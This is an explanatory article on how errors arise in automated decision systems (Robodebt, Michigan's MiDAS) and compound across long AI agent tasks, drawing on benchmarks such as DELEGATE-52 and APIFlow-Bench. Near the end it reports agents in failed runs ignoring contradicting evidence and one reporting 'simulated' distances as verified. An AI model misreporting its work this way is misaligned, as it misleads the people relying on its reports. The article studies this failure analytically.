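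Suppose an agency receives a million claims, of which 1%, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 9,000 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones (5% of 990,000), or 58,500 in total. About 85% of the flagged claims are honest, although the system classifies almost 95% of all claims correctly. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same system would flag 90,000 fraudulent claims and 45,000 honest ones, so only a third of the flagged claims would be honest.

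The agency can raise the threshold to flag fewer honest people, but it will then miss more fraud. For the table below, we assume that the scores of honest and fraudulent claims follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the second row matches the example.

| Honest claims cleared | Honest claims flagged | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
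| 90% | 99,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 91% |
| 95% | 49,500 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 85% |
| 99% | 9,900 | about 7,260 | about 2,740 | 58% |
| 99.9% | 990 | about 4,350 | about 5,650 | 19% |

The threshold that looks best depends on whose costs the agency counts. Suppose a missed fraud costs $3,000, while a false accusation costs the agency $50 in paperwork and the accused person $950 in lost money and time. An agency that counts only its own costs will choose the threshold that clears 95% of honest claims, which costs about $5.5 million, compared with $6.5 million at 90% and $8.7 million at 99%. If it also counts the costs to accused people, the 95% threshold costs $52.5 million, while either of the stricter ones costs about $18 million.

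Flagging still gives investigators a good place to start, because fraud is about fifteen times as common among the 58,500 flagged claims as among all claims. Problems arise when an agency treats a flag as proof of fraud.

Sending a questionnaire and taking silence as an admission does not solve the problem. Silence is evidence of fraud only if dishonest people are more likely than honest people to stay silent. If 40% of the flagged people in each group fail to reply, 19,800 of the 23,400 who don't reply are honest, which is still 85%. Both the Australian and the Michigan system treated silence as an admission.

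### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. For some years before that, the department had compared welfare records with tax records, and its staff had reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Robodebt automated the comparison and left recipients to disprove the result.

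The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes the method. The software divided a person's annual pay, taken from tax records, evenly across the year's fortnights and compared this average with the earnings the person had declared for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment of part of the benefit if they could not.

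For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in total, then lose the job and correctly declare no earnings during 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If, under a simplified benefit rule, each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the department would conclude that it had overpaid A$425 a fortnight and demand A$5,525, although the person owes nothing.

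The yearly total in this calculation is correct, but the errors in individual fortnights don't cancel out. While the person was working, the average was A$1,000 below their real pay, but they got no credit for the difference because they received no benefits then.

Errors also depended on the employment dates used. In the account of the scheme that Self-Employed Australia reproduces from the later public inquiry, the department often spread pay over whatever employment period the employer had given. The example produced a false debt because the period was recorded as the full year, and an accurate six-month period would have given the right result. Even accurate dates did not help people whose pay varied within a job. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed the scheme for the inquiry. His article in The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common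 sense*, points out that stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Before the scheme began, legal advice from 2014 warned that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. Yet the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. After public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. It ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

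The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department's staff during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It made no finding of corruption against the other four people. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Better statistics would probably not have shortened the delay much, because lawyers had warned officials before the first letter went out.

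In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. The average demand was about A$4,100, and the average recovery about A$2,000. Some of these people may have owed something, but averaging could not establish how much. The government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

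After that A$112 million settlement, evidence from the public inquiry led to a further claim, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Of this, A$475 million is compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. In September the government said it would exempt the payments from tax and income tests, and recipients are expected to get them before the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme stopped, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

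SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include about A$1 billion in demands that the government cancelled before collecting them. Refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued fraud findings for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency from 2013 until August 2015. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants accused of fraud, Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on logic trees, which are fixed sequences of yes-or-no rules, and the agency had written them.

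When an employer's wage report did not match a claimant's record, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to reply, and everyone else had 14. The software could not distinguish lies from mistakes. Its logic trees treated a late or missing reply as proof of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.

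MiDAS then issued a notice, usually at night, demanding repayment of the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand letter, and the agency could then seize the claimant's tax refunds and part of their wages.

A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, and that the questionnaire explain what would happen to people who didn't respond. The agency did neither for its automatic findings. Two of CSG's other recommendations amounted to lowering the threshold for finding fraud. It encouraged the agency to make staff less reluctant to find fraud, and to spread earnings evenly over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible details.

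The agency later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* puts the total at 43,928 reversals, or 70%. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports 93%, but only for the first 22,427 cases reviewed.

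The lower rate in cases with an investigator suggests that people caught some errors. It doesn't measure how many, because the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case, and the investigators used the same logic trees as the software.

According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most reversals of fraud findings involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. In those cases, the system may have correctly identified the overpayment but wrongly found fraud, and the fraud accusation brought the penalty.

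Other reversals resulted from a fault very like Robodebt's. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, it had averaged wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, so honest benefit claims in the last eight weeks would look like fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

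The state set out to refund more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the settlement is split among about 3,200 people, or about $6,250 each before legal fees. The fraud cases under review had involved 49,910 people. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer found.

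The agency has also made the opposite error, paying billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan. A later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025) reports that a judge approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025 with people who alleged that the agency had improperly clawed back benefits without notice. That case is weaker evidence about software than MiDAS is, because an agency can fail to notify people with or without automation.

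### What a wrong decision costs

An expected-loss calculation counts a $2,000 loss the same whether it falls on a bank or on someone who has just lost a job, but the person without a job may miss rent. Fraud findings add to the harm by stopping current benefits and multiplying the debt. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, for a total of five times the alleged overpayment. She learned the full amount from her credit report while considering bankruptcy, and later filed for it.

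Her own actions make her case less clear-cut. She admitted that she had deleted emails from the agency and left its letters unread because she was no longer claiming benefits. Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, conceded that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. The agency sent its questionnaires and findings to a former address and took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. People often make small mistakes with official letters, and these become very expensive when a system treats each one as evidence of guilt.

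Responding promptly did not always help. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Justice Megan Cavanagh recounts how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, before it had resolved the dispute. He had been eligible for benefits all along, and in September 2015 the agency declared its findings void. It later returned his money.

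Another claimant needed a year and a half to clear her name, according to Northern Express (2025). Her part-time job paid her every two weeks, so she declared half of each payslip as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud.

The cost of an appeal keeps small errors from being corrected. If an appeal takes $500 worth of time and has a 60% chance of success, it is worthwhile only for debts above about $833. Someone with a false debt of $600 is better off paying it, and the agency will then record the payment as a successful recovery.

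Compensation cannot repair the worst outcomes. The Australian inquiry found that Robodebt had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The average demand, A$4,100, does not indicate harm this severe. The severity of a decision system's error depends as much on the recipient's circumstances as on the amount, and the agency usually knows much less about those circumstances than about the debt.

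### Why a fixed rule repeats its fault

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same inputs, so a fault in it affects every matching case until somebody changes the rule. A caseworker who misjudges one file may still get a similar one right the next day.

Suppose 100,000 people have irregular jobs. If caseworkers independently misjudge 5% of these people's files, about 5,000 people will get a wrong decision, give or take about 140. Now suppose a programmer writes a rule to replace the caseworkers, and there is a 5% chance that it misjudges everyone with irregular work. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000. Switching to the rule therefore leaves the average unchanged but makes a very large failure much more likely.

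The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. Robodebt looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who did seasonal work every year could receive a false debt for each year. Three years like the one in the A$26,000 example would add up to A$16,575 in false debts. An overall error rate does not show this concentration, which is one reason to monitor errors by subgroup. A false debt can also spread to other records and lead other organisations to reject the person.

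A fault that repeats is easier to find and repair. If a rule misjudges 5% of cases, a reviewer who checks 60 random files has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Once someone identifies the fault, the agency can search its database for every matching case. Australia cancelled all the demands that relied on averaging, so it did not have to judge hundreds of thousands of people one by one. Michigan reversed its findings based on quarterly averages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages.

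### What appeals reveal

Appeals are a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong, though they are a natural source of data on errors, since the people affected have a reason to look for them and tribunals give reasons for their rulings. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. An agency that counted only successful appeals would therefore have put its error rate at about 7% at most. The later review of the other cases reversed 65% of all the findings.

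The share of appeals that succeed can overstate a system's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives MiDAS an error rate of 92% because only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding confirmed. The agency itself reversed a similar share, 85%, of the findings made by computer alone. The people who appealed may therefore not have been so unusual, and most of those who did not appeal also had a good case.

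Appeals also give almost no information about false negatives, since few people contest a decision that pays them money they should not have. Random audits can find this missed fraud as well as the wrongful accusations that appeals reveal.

An agency can learn more from why appeals succeed than from how many do. When a claimant wins because of a lost payslip, the agency learns about one file, but when a tribunal rejects income averaging, it learns about every debt that relied on that method. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected Robodebt's method, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued until 2019.

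To address this gap, the public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that departments have a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish those that matter for law or policy. The commission also proposed giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions, publishing the rules behind them, and pausing debt recovery during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it to continue. The pause would probably help individuals most, since it stops an error from costing them money before anyone has checked it. It would prevent harms like Michigan's seizure of Bauserman's tax refund.

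### Generative and decision systems compared

The contrast between generative and decision systems is a matter of degree, and the table describes typical uses.

| | Generative systems | Automated decision systems |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | From under 2% to more than 60%, depending largely on what counts as one error | Can be low across all cases and high among flagged ones: 5% of honest claims but 85% of flags in the fraud example |
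| Severity per error | Usually small, because the user can ignore or correct the output | Often substantial, because an organisation acts on the result: an average demand of about A$4,100 under Robodebt |
| Spread of severity | Very wide, from a wrong date to advice that contributes to a death | Narrower in money, because a rule sets the amount, but wide in its effects on people's lives |
| Who notices | The user, if they know the subject; omissions often escape everyone | The person accused, sometimes only after losing money; wrongly approved claims often go unnoticed |
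| Can the error be reversed? | Easily before anyone uses the output, less so once someone has acted on it or copied it into a record | Money can be repaid, often years later; bankruptcy, illness and death are much harder or impossible to undo |

These differences come mostly from how people use the systems. An AI customer-service agent that refuses a refund is a generative system, but for the customer it works as a decision system. An AI-written medical note also works as one if an insurer later relies on it to reject a claim.

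The contrast fails most clearly when an organisation uses a language model to decide cases. A benefits agency might, for example, have a model read each file and recommend whether to accuse the claimant. The model can invent or omit a fact, as it might in a summary, but here the agency may stop someone's income because of the error. The model can also write a fluent explanation for a wrong decision, which a busy official may find more convincing than a bare score.

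Such a system's faults could also be harder to trace than those of a fixed rule. If it were as inconsistent from run to run as the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, two claimants with identical circumstances could receive different decisions, and a successful appeal by one would be little evidence that the other's decision was wrong. The agency would have to reopen every file to find the wrong decisions, whereas a database search could list those caused by income averaging. An inconsistent system could still make the same error in many cases. A model that usually, but not always, misreads irregular work could harm nearly as many people as Robodebt's rule did, and its correct decisions would make the pattern harder to see.

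## How errors compound within a long task

The error rates given so far are for single answers, notes or decisions. An agent that repairs a program or books a trip takes dozens of steps, and a mistake at one step can spoil all the work that follows. A system that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can therefore fail at most of its long tasks.

### The independent-step formula

Suppose an agent has the same chance e of an error at every step, and a task has n steps. If the task succeeds only when every step does, then

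P(success) = (1 − e)^n

With 99% reliability per step, the agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Its success rate falls below one half at 69 steps. For a small error rate e per step, the success rate reaches one half at roughly 0.69/e steps, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can go about ten times as far, or 693 steps at 99.9% reliability. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, an agent must average no more than about one error in 950 steps.

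The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never repairs one, and that every error is fatal. Real agents violate all three assumptions. A coding agent may see a test fail and correct the faulty line, and a clumsy sentence does not ruin a report. In both cases the formula underestimates the agent's chance of success. It overestimates that chance when later steps are harder than earlier ones, for instance because the agent has more to keep track of.

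Clustered errors also make the formula too pessimistic. If 5% of steps go wrong, 100 runs of 20 steps each contain 100 errors. If those errors are independent, about 36 runs have none, but if they all fall in five runs, the other 95 have none.

### Half-lives for agents

The research organisation METR gave AI agents software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks and compared the results with how long people took over the same tasks. Its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), describes each agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it.

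A very simple curve fits these results, according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, success declines like the radioactivity of an isotope:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of its four-hour tasks. By the same formula, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its half-life, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

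For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the half-life was 59 minutes. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He suggested that the constant-hazard model fits because a long task is a series of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. That would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

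He presented the constant-hazard model as a starting assumption and asked for a proper statistical test. There was already some reason to doubt it, because METR found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons across all its AI models, whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of about three.

### A hazard that falls with length

Hamilton (2026) carried out such a test on METR's data, using the Weibull distribution, a standard curve from the study of survival times. One common way to write it is

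P(success) = exp(−(λt)^k)

The parameter λ sets the overall level of the hazard, and k sets how the hazard changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has lasted longer is less likely to fail in the next moment.

Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up his earlier hypothesis. He was persuaded because every model departed from a constant hazard in the same direction, and by a statistically significant amount. He noted that the better fit alone proved little, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

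The estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for people is about 0.37. Newer models have improved because their λ is lower, while k has changed little. The table shows what these values of k imply for an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
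| One eighth | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first predicted, and worse on short ones. The worse performance on short tasks matters more to anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a one-hour half-life would have a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds under a constant hazard, but only about 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. The 3-second figure is itself uncertain, because METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The data are not enough to determine which curve is right. A company that needs 99% reliability will learn more by testing its agent many times on short tasks than by extrapolating from the 50% horizon.

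It is also unclear whether the hazard falls during a task. METR's results show whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, not when they went wrong. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the easier half have a half-life of three hours. The hazard is constant in every task, yet overall success is 46% at one hour and 32% at two hours, well above the 21% that squaring the one-hour rate would give. Agents fail most of the hard tasks even at shorter lengths, so the successes at longer lengths come mostly from the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, both for tasks of different difficulty and for people of different ability. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to measure the damage at several points within the same run.

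### DELEGATE-52

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, did this for document editing. Their Microsoft Research benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks do not require.

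Every edit comes with an instruction that undoes it. In one environment, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so the researchers can measure damage by comparing the final document with the original, without needing an expert to write a reference answer for every edit.

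The comparison uses a separate program for each field. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not. General-purpose methods were poor substitutes. On the harder comparisons, where the two versions were of similar length, GPT 5.4's similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the specialised scores, which suggests that a damaged document can look much like an intact one.

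Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips each, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a fresh session, so the model received the current document but not its history. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a drop of at least 10 points | Share of all losses from such drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% | 86.3% |
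| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points out of 100, which the researchers describe as corrupting 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50 points. The researchers counted a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field where most models (17 of 19) met it.

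In most round trips the document comes back almost intact, but in a few its score falls by 10 to 30 points or more. Drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip account for 81% to 97% of the losses, depending on the model. Averaging across runs makes the decline look smooth, as if each edit did a little damage.

Average losses can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19.2 points per run to large drops, but only 38% of its runs had any, so the affected runs must have lost about 50 points each. Small errors accounted for about 3 points per run. Most people who gave it such work would get back a nearly intact document, but a sizeable minority would get back a badly damaged one. The losses within a task therefore resemble those of hypothetical system B more than those of system A.

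A large drop may still be the sum of many small errors within one edit. Splitting a ledger, for example, touches every entry, so a model that garbles one entry in eight during the split would show a single large drop. The finding rules out slow decay from one edit to the next, but not this kind of accumulation.

Weaker models mostly damage a document by deleting content, which a user may notice because the document becomes shorter. The frontier models more often alter content, so a user has to read closely to find the damage.

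These results suggest that the hazard falls during a long task. GPT 5.4 had a large drop in 13.9% of its first round trips. If that chance had stayed constant, 78% of its runs would have had at least one large drop by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. This is probably partly because the most fragile documents failed first, as in the example of hard and easy tasks. It is also because most environments have fewer than ten edits, so some edits repeat, and a model that handled an edit once will probably handle it again. In a smaller experiment, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating the same round trip ten times and 66.9 after a mixture of edits, so new kinds of edits lowered the score more than length alone did.

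Other difficulties have a larger effect as a task gets longer. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files raised its score by 0.4 points after the first round trip and by 6.3 points after the tenth. In a test extended to 100 interactions, its score kept falling, though more slowly, and reached 58.7.

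Several features of the test limit how well its scores reflect ordinary use. The short documents probably make the scores too favourable, while other features probably make them too harsh. Users usually want an edit without its reversal, and the test does not show which of the two went wrong. A user might also notice that half a ledger had vanished and ask for a correction, whereas the simulation continues with the damaged copy.

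Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by an average of 6 points, even though a model that can search and replace need not retype the whole document. The set-up was basic, and they do not present it as the best available. A specialised editing agent that changes only the relevant lines could perform much better. The models also date from no later than early 2026, and scores had risen quickly until then. GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, 16 months later, scored 71.5. The exact loss of 25 points will therefore become outdated sooner than the finding that a few bad edits cause most of the damage.

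### Worse and better than the formula

Two other benchmarks compare long tasks directly with the independent-step formula, and they reach opposite conclusions.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models with publicly available weights on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They classed tasks that would take a person up to 5 minutes as short, 5 to 30 minutes as medium, 30 to 120 minutes as long, and more than 120 minutes as very long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the model completed only 22.2% of the long tasks. Mistral Nemo also fell short of its prediction, completing 12.1% of medium tasks rather than 28.6%.

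Correlated errors alone do not explain the shortfall, although Khanal and colleagues attribute it to them because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. For a given error rate, clustering makes error-free runs more common, as in the example of 100 runs. Success falls below the formula's prediction only if the first fatal error becomes more likely, which seems to have happened in their data. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the model completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Errors had little time to accumulate by then, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start.

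The shortfall also depends on treating a long task as four short ones. Measured by human working time, a long task is at least six times as long as a short one. A factor of six gives a predicted success rate of 0.758^6, or 19%, slightly less than Qwen3 30B achieved. Even with a factor of four, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model completed 62.6% of the long tasks, more than twice the predicted 29.5%.

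Human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks lasting 45 to 60 minutes for a person might take an agent 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length took 15 to 25. On a scale that gives credit for partly completed work, the average score in software fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

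A second benchmark controls the number of steps more directly. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company Postman, has an agent work with simulated online services through an API, the interface programs use to exchange data. In one subtask, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report it with its reference number. The researchers tested each subtask separately and in chains of up to 20.

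OpenAI's gpt-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass 0.949^20, or about 35%, of the 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. That figure comes from only 55 runs in eleven simulated services, though even the lower end of its 90% confidence interval (45.5% to 90.9%) is above the prediction. The gap is similar for all 19 models pooled, which passed 74.4% against a predicted 41.4%. The pooled figures exclude two services that contained many chains no model ever passed.

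The grading explains part of the gap. To pass a chain, an agent has to get the last subtask right, along with any earlier subtasks that later work depends on. It can skip or fail some of the others without penalty. Successful runs on the pooled 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so the number of steps that had to go right was well below 20, and an exponent of 20 overstates the difficulty.

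Wan and colleagues suggest that competence is also correlated across subtasks, because a model that can handle the early part of a service can usually handle the later part. Their results fit this well. In two of the nine services in the pooled figures, the models passed only 4% and 18% of the 20-subtask chains. They must have passed about 92% in the other seven, almost the same as the 93% they achieved on separate subtasks. In the two services with low pass rates, the agents usually changed the system correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer.

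The two benchmarks' results differ less than their headline comparisons suggest. In both, most models did better than the prediction that treats errors at each step as independent, and that prediction changes greatly with the number of steps the researcher assumes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on them. Short tests can also mislead. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions and 16 points apart after 20. For now, anyone who plans to give an agent 100-step tasks has to test it on tasks of that length.

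### Recovery

One more number lets the simple formula take account of recovery. Let r be the chance that the agent, or someone checking its work, repairs an error before it does lasting damage. A step is then fatal with probability e × (1 − r), and

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step and repairs none of its errors completes 37% of 100-step tasks. It completes 61% if it repairs half of its errors and 90% if it repairs nine in ten, the same rate as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

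Agents often fail to fix errors even when they have the information to find them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, they recorded where the first fatal error entered, how it spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and how the agents responded. In runs where they could measure position, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and took a median of two thirds of the run to show in the result.

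A run from a simulated software company illustrates the pattern. An agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up in the company chat, then sent its question to somebody else and waited for a reply. When the run ended 81 turns later, the agent was still reporting that it was waiting.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, as when one noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents sometimes changed course, but they typically made a new plan that kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem soon returned in another form.

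No response in the 95 runs fully removed the error, but this is little evidence of how often agents recover, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs and, in each, at an error that had contributed to the failure. If the agents had repaired the error, the run would usually have been left out of the sample. Agents do repair some errors. In 11 runs, the researchers placed the fatal error later than a human labeller had, and in most of these the earlier mistake was real but the agents had fixed it. Estimating r would require following every error in both successful and failed runs.

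The annotations are also somewhat uncertain, because an AI model, Claude, made them all and the researchers have not yet compared them with a second set made by humans. As a partial check, Claude's choice of the fatal step was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that already had one. The broad finding that errors enter early is more secure than the exact percentages, because the human labels mark the step that decided the failure, and in 37 runs Claude traced the problem to an earlier point.

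### Early checks and checkpoints

If errors enter early and surface late, checking the plan prevents more wasted work than checking the finished product. Wang and colleagues judged that defining the task at the outset, including what the agent may do and what counts as success, could have helped in 67% of the failures. They judged that an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have helped in 74%. These figures are opinions, as nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place.

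The judge should have evidence besides the agent's own account. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside evidence, such as a test result or a new check of the database. Asking an agent to keep notes is not an adequate substitute. When Khanal and colleagues gave their ten models a scratchpad for important observations, none did better on the long tasks, and some did worse.

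A checkpoint saves the state of the work so that the agent can return to it. Suppose a 100-step task at 99% reliability per step has a checkpoint after every 10 steps. The agent completes each 10-step block without error 90.4% of the time. If a perfect check follows each block and the agent can retry a failed block once, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 37% to 91%. If the check catches only 80% of failed blocks, the chance is 76%.

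Checkpoints also reduce the work lost to failure. An agent that is checked only at the end, and starts over after each failure, needs about 273 steps on average to complete the task. With a perfect check after each block and unlimited retries, it needs about 111.

All of this assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Agents as inconsistent as those that Rabanser and colleagues tested may well succeed on a retry. The APIFlow-Bench results suggest the same, since every model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed between 42% and 86% all five times. But a retry does not help if the agent returns to the same bad plan, so the agent or its supervisor has to correct the plan first. Wang and colleagues estimated that going back to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the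 plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have repeated it. If three in five bad blocks fail again for such a reason, the 91% falls to 53%.

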